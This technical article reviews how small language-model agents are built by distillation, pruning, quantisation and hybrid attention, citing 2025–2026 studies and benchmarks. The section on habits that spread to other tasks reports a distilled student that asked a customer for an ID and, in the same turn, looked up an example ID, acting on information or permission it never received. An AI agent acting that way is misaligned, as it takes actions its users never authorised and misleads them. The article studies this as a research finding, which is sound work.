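| Student that guesses | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

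The first version of D gives a better score to the student that guesses, because that student covers everything the teacher might do, even though it picks the wrong tool a third of the time. The reversed version gives a better score to the student that settles on one good tool, which is normally the better behavior for an agent that has to act.

Computing the full sum at every token takes a lot of compute. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a common shortcut that uses only the token the student wrote. Training makes that token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise.

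### A misspelt city

In a shortened version of the Helsinki task, the agent requests the forecast in the first turn and passes a temperature to the converter in the second. If the first call misspells the city, the tool returns an error, and the agent should use the second turn to request the forecast again.

The teacher misspells the city in 10 of 1,000 training runs, while the student misspells it in 200 of 1,000. A fifth of the student's runs therefore reach a state that only 1% of its training examples covered. In the other 99% of examples, the second turn converted a temperature, so after a misspelling the student may well convert a temperature it never received.

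Suppose the student gets the second turn right 95% of the time after a forecast and 30% of the time after an error. On the teacher's runs, where 99% of first turns return a forecast, it would score 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 94%. On its own runs, where only 80% do, it scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%. Scoring the student on the teacher's runs therefore overstates how well it does on its own, and each further turn gives it another chance to reach a situation that is rare in its training data.

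More trajectories from the same teacher would help only slowly, since 99% of them would contain no error. On-policy distillation produces the missing examples of errors, because the student misspells the city during training and the teacher scores what the student does next.

### Pruning first, then distillation

Distillation can also repair a model after structured pruning, in which case the student is a cut-down copy of its teacher. This combination of pruning and distillation is often called Minitron, after a family of models that NVIDIA published in 2024.

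Developers first have to decide what to remove. Dong and colleagues describe a simple measure that adds up the absolute values of the weights in each channel. A channel with weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 scores 1.2, so it is kept over one with weights 0.1, −0.1 and 0.05, which scores 0.25. A channel with small weights can still matter if its inputs are large, so Minitron runs sample text through the model and measures the size of each channel's outputs instead.

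Removing a channel from a model's vectors shrinks every matrix that takes those vectors as input or produces them as output. In Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, pruning left the vectors with 70% of their original width, so a matrix that turns one such vector into another kept only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of its weights.

The cuts damage the model, so the original then teaches the pruned copy with the first of the four losses. This takes far less text than training a small model from scratch, because the copy keeps most of the parent's weights. But it may not regain every skill equally. Bielik-Minitron-7B, which its developers also pruned and distilled, did much worse than its parent on Prejzner's tasks at 8 bits, though its smaller size or later training could also explain the gap.

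### Why did the R1-distilled models do so badly?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also used R1's written solutions to train several smaller models. On ACBench, Dong and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 70% | 43.6% |
| Workflow generation | 44% | 20% |
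| Progress in planning puzzles | 33% | 1% |
| School maths in one long response | 61% | near zero |

Qwen2.5-3B with 4-bit AWQ weights made 23% progress in the planning puzzles, far more than the distilled 7B model, even though it has less than half as many parameters and a quarter of the precision.

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that R1 had little training as an agent, so a small model could not learn tool use from its solutions. The second is that a small model has limited capacity, so learning mathematics displaces other skills.

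One of their own results is hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation. On workflow generation, the distilled 1.5B model beat the distilled 7B and 8B models, although it should have had the least capacity. Kong and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the explanation. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model by on-policy distillation from three teachers at once, one each for maths with a code tool, household tasks and customer service. The student scored 51.1% on the maths and 86.9% on the household tasks. Students trained with only the relevant teacher scored 52.4% on the maths and 85.5% on the household tasks. A 4B model evidently has enough capacity for both, though a 0.5B model might not.

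The same experiments support the idea that the training material is the cause. When Kong and colleagues trained the student only on maths without tools, the share of test runs in which it tried to use an available code tool fell from 70.4% to 14.4%. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 38.0%, so the student had lost the habit of calling the tool without becoming worse at maths. Adding a teacher that used code raised the share of runs with a tool attempt to 74.4%.

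The ACBench comparison is also flawed, because DeepSeek built its distilled 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, rather than from the general model it is compared with. The mathematics model may never have had some of the missing tool skills. The results are a good reason not to use such a model as an agent, but they don't measure how much damage distillation did.

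### Teaching the whole procedure

If reasoning alone is the wrong thing to distil, the obvious alternative is to distil complete agent runs. Kang and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could search a copy of Wikipedia and run Python code, with at most five steps per question. The training set had only 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics questions, and they discarded the runs in which the teacher got the answer wrong.

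The teacher itself solved 79.2% of 500 maths problems when it reasoned in plain text, but only 69.2% as an agent. In plain text it tended to start by working out what the problem required, while as an agent it started with something like "I will calculate the sum" and went straight to code.

Kang and colleagues corrected this with a "first-thought prefix". The teacher writes the opening step of an ordinary solution. The software then places that step at the start of the agent's first thought, and the teacher continues as an agent from there. Kang and colleagues use the prefix only to produce the training data, so the student needs no special prompt later.

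A second addition works when the student is in use. At each step, the student writes eight candidate actions, the software discards those whose code fails, and the most common result wins. The table gives the average score over eight tests:

| Student | Reasoning distillation | Same, with retrieval | Agent distillation | With first-thought prefix | With prefix and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
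| 0.5B | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.6 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that each student matches or beats the next larger model trained with reasoning distillation. The 3B student clearly does, passing the 7B model even without the two additions. The 1.5B student slightly passes the 3B model. The 0.5B student needs the voting to reach 21.9 against the 1.5B model's 21.2, and it stays behind the 1.5B model with retrieval. Voting requires the student to write about eight times as much text at each step, which cancels much of the computation saved by using a smaller model.

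With tools, the 7B student scores 42.6, which is higher than its 32B teacher without tools (39.5) but lower than the teacher with the same tools (46.0). Tools also account for part of the students' lead over models trained by reasoning distillation, which could not run code and received documents only once, at the start.

The first-thought prefix helped with maths, but agents trained with it searched less often, perhaps because a reflective opening makes a model more likely to state facts from memory. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need three facts each, the prefix lowered the 0.5B student's score from 7.0 to 3.4 and the 7B student's from 19.6 to 17.6.

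### When the teacher no longer recognises the situation

On-policy distillation gives the student examples of its own errors, but it assumes that the teacher can correct them. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found signs that this assumption becomes less reliable as a run gets longer. They measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which shows how unexpected the tokens were to the teacher. (A perplexity of 5 corresponds to a choice between five equally likely tokens.) This perplexity rose from turn to turn, and another 100 training steps hardly lowered it.

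Their explanation is that small errors accumulate until the run is unlike anything the teacher has seen. High perplexity alone doesn't prove this, because the teacher's perplexity should also be high when the student does something plainly wrong. *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) makes the explanation more convincing with a second measurement. The two models' probabilities for the same tokens differed less in later turns, while the student's predictions remained uncertain there.

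Both findings can be true. Early in a run, the student might give a token a probability of 90% and the teacher 30%, which gives the student a clear correction. Later, the student might give a token 30% and the teacher 20%. The teacher's probability is lower for the second token, but it is closer to the student's, and neither model strongly favors any one action.

Li and colleagues' method, Guided-OPD, lets the teacher take some of the turns so that early training runs stay close to those the teacher would produce. The teacher takes each turn with probability β, and the student takes it otherwise. A turn includes both the thought and the action, so the models never switch in the middle of a tool call. β starts at 1 and falls to 0 over the first 80% of training, after which the student acts alone. The student's own turns are trained with D(p_S ‖ p_T), which corrects its behavior, while the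 teacher's turns use D(p_T ‖ p_S), which trains the student to imitate the teacher.

The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. The tests were ALFWorld (household chores described in text), ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows the average share of tasks completed:

| Model | Untrained | Plain on-policy distillation | Guided-OPD |
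|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.6% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| 1.7B | 6.6% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 4B | 17.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| Teacher, 30B | 27.7% | – | – |

Li and colleagues point out that the 4B student beats its teacher on average score, 42.6 to 41.4. That average includes credit for partly finished tasks in ScienceWorld and WebShop, but the student completes slightly fewer tasks than the teacher.

Withdrawing the teacher was essential. With β fixed at 0.25, the 1.7B student completed 16.1% of the tasks. With β fixed at 0.75, it completed only 14.8%, although its partial credit rose. A student that always has the teacher's help seems to learn good individual steps but not how to finish a run that has gone wrong.

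### Weighting the decisions that matter

Plain distillation weights every turn equally, whether the agent is choosing the tool that decides the outcome or taking a routine step. *ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcome of the run to distinguish these two kinds of turn.

After each run, the teacher reads the whole trajectory, learns whether it succeeded, and writes a short rule about what worked or went wrong. The software then checks how much the rule changes the teacher's probability for each token of the student's actions:

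Δ = ln p_T(token, given the rule) − ln p_T(token)

weight = max(0, 2σ(k × d × Δ) − 1)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, k sets the sensitivity, and d is 1 after a success and −1 after a failure. The weight of an action is the average over its tokens.

Suppose a run failed because the agent looked up an account before asking for the customer's ID. The rule to ask first lowers the teacher's probability for the lookup from 60% to 20%, so Δ = −1.1, and with k = 1 the weight is 0.5. If the run had succeeded, the same drop would have had a weight of zero, because the advice would contradict the result.

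In ALFWorld runs, the top 20% of turns received 74.2% of this credit. This is limited evidence about how agents work, because the credit measures where the teacher's judgment changes, not which action caused the outcome. When Zhao and colleagues left a run unchanged but told the teacher it had the opposite result, the credit changed substantially for 55.2% of the turns.

ToolOPD combines the weighted distillation with reinforcement learning, which makes the actions from successful runs more likely. The teacher is a 4B Qwen3 model that has already had such training:

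| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop, completed | Search questions | BFCL, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, untrained | 0.8 | 2.3 | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.6B, ToolOPD | 56.9 | 58.6 | 32.4 | 3.3 |
| 1.7B, untrained | 10.9 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 11.8 |
| 1.7B, ToolOPD | 62.6 | 55.7 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Teacher, 4B | 43.4 | 46.1 | 40.4 | 32.3 |

(The untrained 1.7B model and the teacher have identical WebShop results, which looks like a copying error.)

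Most of the improvement comes from plain distillation rather than the weighting. On ALFWorld, the 0.6B student completed 14.8% of the tasks with reinforcement learning alone, 53.9% after adding plain distillation of its actions, and 59.4% with the full method. These percentages are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, so the last gain would be seven tasks.

The baselines also vary widely between papers. A 0.6B Qwen3 student trained with plain on-policy distillation scored 29.8% on ALFWorld in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and 76.6% in Tan and colleagues'. Both teams used a 4B teacher trained by reinforcement learning, but Tan and colleagues' was much stronger. A method's lead over the baseline in the same paper is therefore more informative than its final score.

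### Habits that spread to other tasks

The student models discussed so far were mostly trained and tested on similar tasks. In November 2026, Kong and colleagues trained a 4B student with one specialist teacher at a time and tested it on other tasks as well. Its performance on those other tasks sometimes improved greatly and sometimes dropped greatly.

Training on maths with a code tool helped the student in every test. On household tasks, its success rate rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. It searched longer and was more likely to try something different after the message "Nothing happens". On τ²-bench, its score rose from 41.5% to 51.0%. In the shop tasks, it more often made all the necessary lookups before acting.

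Training on household tasks instead lowered the student's τ²-bench score from 41.5% to 6.6%. The student had stopped waiting for answers. In one run it wrote, "Could you please provide your user ID?" and, in the same turn, looked up `sara_doe_496`, an example ID from the tool's description. The customer never saw the question, because the harness doesn't deliver text that comes with a tool call. The share of turns with a request that also contained a tool call rose from 0.04% before training to 94.3% afterwards. In 55.8% of the runs after training, the student acted on information or permission it had asked for but not received.

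The household teacher almost never did this on τ²-bench, where it scored 46.0%, so the student had not copied the bad habit from it. In a simulated house, all information comes from actions, and the student apparently learned that as a general rule.

Adding a customer-service teacher removed the problem. The student with both teachers scored 68.9% on τ²-bench and kept its score of 83.4% on the household tasks. Adding the maths teacher instead helped only partly, and the τ²-bench score stayed at 34.0%. Training with several teachers protects the skills they cover, but an agent will meet tasks that none of them covered.

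Kong and colleagues therefore looked for a fix that uses only household data. They compared the teacher's probabilities before and after its own reinforcement learning, and left out the 5% of tokens whose probability had fallen by the largest factor. After a short training run, the student scored 29.9% on τ²-bench instead of 11.5%, but lost some of its household skills. Leaving out a random 5% didn't have this effect, and neither did ignoring the markers around tool calls. The score of 29.9% is still well below the original 41.5%, so distilled agents still need to be tested on unrelated tasks.

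### Two released models

Developers of small agents now combine most of these steps. Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* describes a model from August 2026 with 2.6 billion parameters. It learned from about 34 trillion tokens of text, roughly 13,000 per parameter, and then went through four further stages:

1. **Imitation.** Two rounds of training on examples, weighted heavily towards tool use, web search and complete agent runs.
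2. **Specialist teachers.** One for each domain, such as maths, code and tool use.
3. **On-policy distillation.** The student learns from all the specialists.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The student practises inside popular agent harnesses.

In a summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, sergiopaniego adds that the specialist teachers and the student all start from the same version of the model, the one produced by the imitation stage. This should reduce the problem Li and colleagues describe, because the student's text is more likely to be familiar to a teacher with the same origins. It also means the teachers are no larger than the student, so they pass on specialised practice rather than a larger model's knowledge.

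The last stage addresses a different weakness, the kind of mismatch between model and harness that Bielik-Minitron-7B showed. It trains the model inside the harnesses people use, which should make such mismatches rarer. According to the same summary, these harnesses include OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run locally, although at 30 billion parameters it is larger than the small models discussed here. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a distilled version of Meta's larger Muse. According to Verdict, a trade publication, distillation began in the first training phase, when Glimmer learned to match Muse Spark's probabilities on general text. The second phase added longer contexts and many agent runs with detailed reasoning. The third combined imitation, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

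Meta owns the teacher, so it could match the teacher's probabilities from the beginning. A developer who can only buy text from a frontier system can imitate only its answers and trajectories. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's page for the compressed files, explains how to connect the 4-bit version to Hermes Agent, so many users will run a model that is both distilled and quantised. The studies of distilled students above don't test that combination.

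### Which skills carry over?

Small models learn the format of tool calls better than anything else a larger teacher shows them. Before training, Kang and colleagues' 0.5B model scored only 1.8 as an agent, and most of the untrained students often wrote code that was wrong or that the harness couldn't parse. Distillation alone raised the score by 17 points for the 0.5B model and 20 for the 1.5B, but only 3 for the 7B, which could already write usable calls. Much of what the smallest students gained was therefore the ability to write calls that the harness could run.

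Tool choice transfers well as long as the tools and tasks resemble those in training. The BFCL column in the ToolOPD table shows how quickly this ends. For that test, the students had trained on a different collection of tool tasks, and their multi-turn scores barely moved. (The four categories average 4.3 and 15.3, slightly more than the 3.3 and 13.4 in the paper's summary column, but the teacher's 32.3 is far above either.)

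Short plans survive better than longer ones. Two of Kang and colleagues' tests used questions unlike those in training, one with two facts to connect and the other with three:

| Questions | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Teacher, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 31.2 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 45.2 | 49.8 |
| Three facts (MuSiQue) | 5.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 25.2 |

The 0.5B student keeps 63% of its teacher's score with two facts and 22% with three, while the 7B student keeps 91% and 77%.

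Facts remain a weak point even when the student can search for them. Tan and colleagues' method, ATOD, starts with on-policy distillation and gradually shifts to reinforcement learning, so the student can improve beyond its teacher. It did so in the house and the shop, at every size, but never on search questions:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.8% | 86.7% | 42.3% |
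| 1.7B | 80.5% | 89.1% | 45.2% |
| Their teacher, 4B | 76.6% | 82.0% | 48.2% |
| 4B | 85.2% | 78.9% | 49.1% |
| Its teacher, 30B | 80.5% | 75.8% | 50.5% |

Some of these differences amount to only a few tasks, but all three students show the same pattern. Kang and colleagues suggest one cause. Their smaller students searched less often and tended to rely on the first document they found, even if it lacked the answer.

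The closest evidence for long tasks comes from a larger student. In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to imitate 124 runs by a frontier system, GPT-5.6-sol, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. After training, the student completed 27 of the 55 medium tasks, up from 24, and 2 of the 30 hard ones, down from 3. Overall it completed 36.0%, compared with 54.5% for the frontier system. Training on runs from the same benchmark should have made the test easier, but 124 runs are very few, and some of them were failures.

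Recovery from errors is the hardest skill to judge because these studies mostly report completed tasks, not what the agent did after an error. The best indirect evidence comes from Guided-OPD, where a larger fixed share of teacher turns led to fewer finished tasks. Kong and colleagues measured one simple form of recovery, whether the agent changes its next action after "Nothing happens". The 4B student did this 90.8% of the time before training and 94.3% after training with the code tool. Trying something else is therefore not the main difficulty for this model, though the count doesn't measure whether the new action is the right one.

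## How well can compressed models look things up?

An agent can look things up in its context, which holds details such as an order number from an earlier tool result, or use a tool to find them in documents or on websites. Small models can find exact items in their context if they keep a few attention heads. Storing the weights at 8 bits hardly affects this ability, but 4-bit weights can seriously impair it once the context reaches 64,000 tokens. When searching outside the context, specially trained agents with 3 or 4 billion parameters match frontier systems of 2025 on some tests but are far behind on the hardest one.

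### Two orders in one memory

For each new token, an attention layer computes a vector called the query and compares it with all the keys in the KV cache. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, write the output as a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ aᵢ × vᵢ

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product q · kᵢ is larger when the query and the key match better. The exponential function then gives almost all of the weight to a clearly better match.

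A recurrent layer doesn't keep individual tokens. It has a state S, a grid of numbers whose size never changes, and it adds every new token to that grid:

Sₜ = Mₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

output = qₜᵀ Sₜ

The term kₜ vₜᵀ records the new value under the new key, and Mₜ determines how much of the old state remains. In gated DeltaNet, the type of recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, it is

Mₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, fades the whole state, and βₜ controls how much of the content under the new key the layer erases before it writes. (The full version also multiplies the new term by βₜ.)

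The state-space layers in Falcon-H1, a family of hybrid models from 2025, follow the same pattern. They update a state h with each new token x by hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ, and compute the output as yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + Dₜ xₜ.

Suppose a tool returns two orders, and the layer stores their numbers under similar keys, whose product is 0.5 (identical keys would give 1). The agent later needs the number of the first order. In the attention layer, let the two scores inside the exponential be 12 and 6. In the recurrent layers, let nothing fade and let β be 1. The table shows how much of each order number comes back:

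| Memory | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| State that only adds | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the agent looks up the second order instead, gated DeltaNet returns exactly the right value, because it cleared that key before writing. But clearing the key also removed part of the first order. Fading weakens old entries further. With α at 0.99, only 0.7% of an entry is left after 500 tokens, although a trained layer can keep α closer to 1 when it matters.

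A real model has many layers that can help separate such mixtures, but a mixture still does more harm to an identifier than to a meaning. A model that blends "delayed" with "late" will write much the same sentence, but blending two order numbers does not produce an order number.

### How a model finds the value for "scallops"

Each attention layer contains several heads, which make their own comparisons in parallel. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) reports that looking things up depends mostly on a few of these heads. Two kinds of head work together in a mechanism that an earlier paper by the same group named "gather-and-aggregate".

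Their example is a list of keys and values that includes the line "scallops:50". When the model reads this line, a gather head copies information from "scallops" and "50" into the line break that follows, so the line break's vector summarises the pair. When the model later has to give the value for "scallops", an aggregate head compares its query with all the line breaks, finds the one that matches and extracts the 50.

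If lookup depends on a few heads, a developer could save memory by keeping those and replacing the others with recurrent heads, which need no growing cache. Bick and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in artificial lists. They then kept the most important heads, replaced the rest and distilled the original model into the hybrid.

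| Attention heads kept | Six knowledge tests, average | Key-value lookup | Facts from web pages (SWDE) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.8 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 |
| 10 | 56.8 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 |
| 20 | 57.1 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 |
| 512 (original) | 56.0 | 99.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 |

Without any attention heads, the student answers common-sense and science questions as well as before but finds the right value in a list only 13.2% of the time. With 10 heads, about 2% of the total, it finds the right value 99% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B improves similarly, from 16% to 100%, with 10 of its 336 heads.

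The 99% slightly overstates the result, since Bick and colleagues used this same task to choose the heads. SWDE is a fairer test and closer to reading a tool result. On SWDE, the 10-head student scores 71.1, about nine-tenths of the original model's score. Knowledge also does not fully survive without attention. The score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, drops from 46.0 to 39.2, although Bick and colleagues count it among the retrieval tasks.

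At 4,096 tokens, the original model needs 134 MB for its cache, while the hybrid needs 11 MB for its cache and recurrent state combined. But the 11 MB figure assumes that the recurrent state is also cut to an eighth of its size. In a version with 20 attention heads, that cut lowered key-value lookup accuracy from 99.3% to 90%. A 10% error rate would be a serious problem for an agent that has to copy identifiers correctly.

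These findings all concern single lookups by models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Bick and colleagues point out that questions requiring several lookups in a row may depend on other heads.

### Resetting one of the two memories

The two kinds of layer also serve different functions in finished hybrid models. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave a model a context, kept either the KV cache or the recurrent state, reset the other, and then asked a question. The lookup tasks used dictionaries with 15 to 30 entries and lists of 4 to 10 items. Two other tasks tested whether the model still followed an instruction from the context, such as answering only in French or speaking like a pirate.

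| Task | Model | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value for a key | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Find the item at a position | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Answer in the requested language | Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Keep to a persona | Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 14% | 49% |
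| | Falcon-H1-3B | 71% | 6% | 28% |

The models never found the right item with only the recurrent state, even in very short lists. It seems that a model trained with both kinds of layer learns to do exact lookup only through attention. Lack of space can't explain the failure, since a list of four words would hardly fill the state, and the student without attention heads in the previous experiment still found 13% of the items.

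With only the KV cache, the models could often name the language they were supposed to use, yet they answered in English.

A reset puts the model in a condition it never met in training, which alone could make it fail. Afendulev and colleagues therefore ran a second test without a reset. They gave the model the KV cache from one context and the recurrent state from another, with different dictionaries and language instructions in each context. Both models in the table gave the value from the first context in the language specified in the second at least 99% of the time, and Falcon-H1-7B did so 87 to 89% of the time. This suggests that the KV cache supplies the value while the recurrent state carries the language instruction.

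The recurrent state does retain some information about the items. With only that state, Qwen3.5-4B often misidentified absent words as part of a list if they were associated with the words in it, such as "sleep" after a list with "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream". This happened in 87% of tests, compared with 10% for unrelated words. With both memories, the rate was zero. The model also sometimes combined parts of words, misidentifying "sunlight" as part of a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". It made this kind of error in 32% of cases, compared with 18% and 5% when only one of the two parts was in the list.

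These errors would be dangerous for an agent, because file names and function names often consist of a few common parts. The models didn't make them when both memories were intact, but evicting old entries from the KV cache would leave a hybrid with only its recurrent memory of those tokens. The agent might then still format its calls correctly but fill in a plausible file name that doesn't exist. This is a prediction, because Afendulev and colleagues did not test tool calls.

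### How much attention do current small models keep?

Qwen3.5 has three gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B has attention in only 4 of its 42 layers. Every Falcon-H1 block runs attention and a state-space model side by side. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking combines attention with convolutional layers, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*. A convolutional layer processes only a small group of neighbouring tokens, so the model relies on its attention layers to find anything further back.

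Experiments that vary the share of attention and then measure tool calls are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Li, Yang and colleagues, who converted ordinary models into hybrids with different numbers of attention layers. They tested the hybrids on common-sense questions and on RULER, a test of finding items hidden in long texts. Hybrids with a single attention layer scored nearly as well as the original models on the common-sense questions, but RULER scores kept rising with every layer they added.

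Smaller models needed attention in a larger share of their layers. With attention in a quarter of the layers, the hybrid made from Qwen2.5-7B scored 86% on RULER, compared with 94% for the original model, and the hybrid made from Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 54%, compared with 87%. With attention in a third of the layers, the 7B hybrid scored 91% and the 1.5B hybrid scored 70%.

But the choice of layers matters as much as the share. In Qwen2.5-3B, again with a quarter of the layers, Li, Yang and colleagues got from 48% to 86%, depending on how they picked the layers. Bick and colleagues saw a similar effect when they kept 4 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B at regular intervals. The SWDE score was 75.6 when they started from the third layer, compared with 61.1 when they started from the second.

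Both studies converted finished models with little further training. A model trained as a hybrid from the beginning can learn to do its lookups in its attention layers, so these losses probably overstate the risk for Qwen3.5. Its 4B version does well on τ²-bench, where the agent constantly has to copy customer and order numbers, so attention in a quarter of the layers seems to be enough for that kind of work.

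### Long contexts at 8 and 4 bits

Quantisation makes every comparison between query and key less exact, though it doesn't change the architecture. This rarely matters in a short context, which has few wrong entries, but a long context has thousands, any of which could score slightly too high.

The measurements are consistent with this. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) ran five models on RULER at 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Two were small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In some items the model had to find one value among many similar ones, in others several values under one key, and in others a string of 32 random characters, much like the identifiers real tools return.

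At 8,000 tokens, all versions performed about as well as the 16-bit originals. Over the two longer lengths, the 8-bit versions of the small models lost less than 3 points. The 4-bit losses depended on the method:

- **GPTQ** cost Llama-3.1-8B 21 points and Qwen2.5-7B between 3 and 10.
- **NF4**, the default 4-bit format in Hugging Face's software, cost them 31 and 30 points.
- **AWQ** did the least damage of the three on average, losing 1.8 points over all models and tasks, compared with 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4.

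ACBench used texts of at most 40,000 tokens, which may explain why it found so little harm from 4-bit weights when models searched for a hidden fact. Someone running an agent with an 8,192-token window can ignore the problem. Someone who fills 64,000 tokens or more with tool results is better off with 8 bits, or at least with a format other than NF4.

The losses from rounding did not follow the difficulty of the items, although random identifiers might be expected to suffer most. A second test includes texts with no correct item, where the model must report that there is nothing to find. Here NF4 was, puzzlingly, the best format for Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that lost 31 points on RULER. Rounding may make this model more likely to answer "none", which would lower its score on the first test and raise it on the second. An agent using the model would then overlook information in its own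 context more often.

The second test covers 26 languages. NF4 lowered the average score by 14 points in widely used languages other than English, and by less than 5 in English. Most of the 14-point drop comes from one large model, Llama-3.1-70B, which lost 59 points, so the average is weak evidence about small models. All five models date from 2024, and Mekala and colleagues had to extend Qwen2.5 beyond its default window of 32,000 tokens, which could have made it more fragile.

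Newer small models can do much more with a long context than find one item. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of models for Arabic, includes a test with 100 questions on sets of documents such as company reports and legal texts. Each set has about 100,000 tokens, and the model has to combine information from several places to answer.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17% |
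| Qwen3.5-4B | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68% |
| Jais-3-3.7B | 68% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87% |

With 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the drop from 4 to 2 billion parameters is far too large for that. Jais-3-3.7B comes within 9 points of Claude Sonnet 5, which is impressive even though the Jais developers built the test and trained the model specifically for Arabic. Falcon-H1-7B has attention in every block but scores only 9%, so training appears to matter far more than the share of attention across different families.

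### Does a small model use the passage it was given?

Search results usually reach the model as short passages. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) concludes that models of up to 7 billion parameters mostly cannot copy an answer out of such a passage. The study's main result is easy to misread.

Pandey first asked 4-bit models 1,000 factual questions without help and sorted the questions into known and unknown for each model. The models then answered again, either with ordinary search results or with a passage chosen because it contained the correct answer. An answer counted only if it matched the expected text exactly.

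| Correct answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, ordinary search results | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown, passage with the answer | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known, ordinary search results | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known, passage with the answer | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

The 7B model got only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer by itself right, even when it was shown the answer. Accepting longer or partly matching answers raises this to about 21%. When shown a passage, the model also got about four in ten of the questions it had answered correctly by itself wrong.

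However, many of the passages probably did not answer the question. Pandey searched a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia for any passage that contained the words of the correct answer. If the question is where a treaty was signed and the answer is Paris, a passage about a Paris football club would qualify. Such a passage existed for 756 of the 1,000 questions, yet the best search method had one among its top 20 results for only 23% of them. Most of the other passages must have had so little to do with the question that the search engine ranked them lower. Ignoring such a passage is not an error, so the 7B model may well have been right when it declined to answer, which accounted for 24% of its failures.

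The loss of known answers is more believable, though the method exaggerates it. The models score 100% on these questions by definition, so any change in wording can only lower the result. Scores over all questions avoid this problem. In a smaller test with 200 questions, Qwen2.5-3B got 19.5% right without search results and 12.0% with them. Telling it to use the passages only if they helped raised the second score only to 12.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, at 16 bits, fell from 24.0% to 17.5% when given search results. The search engine seldom found the answer in these tests, so the results show that useless passages distract small models, but not whether these models can use good ones.

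Training can change this. The students of Kang and colleagues, which practised with a search tool, clearly gained from having it.

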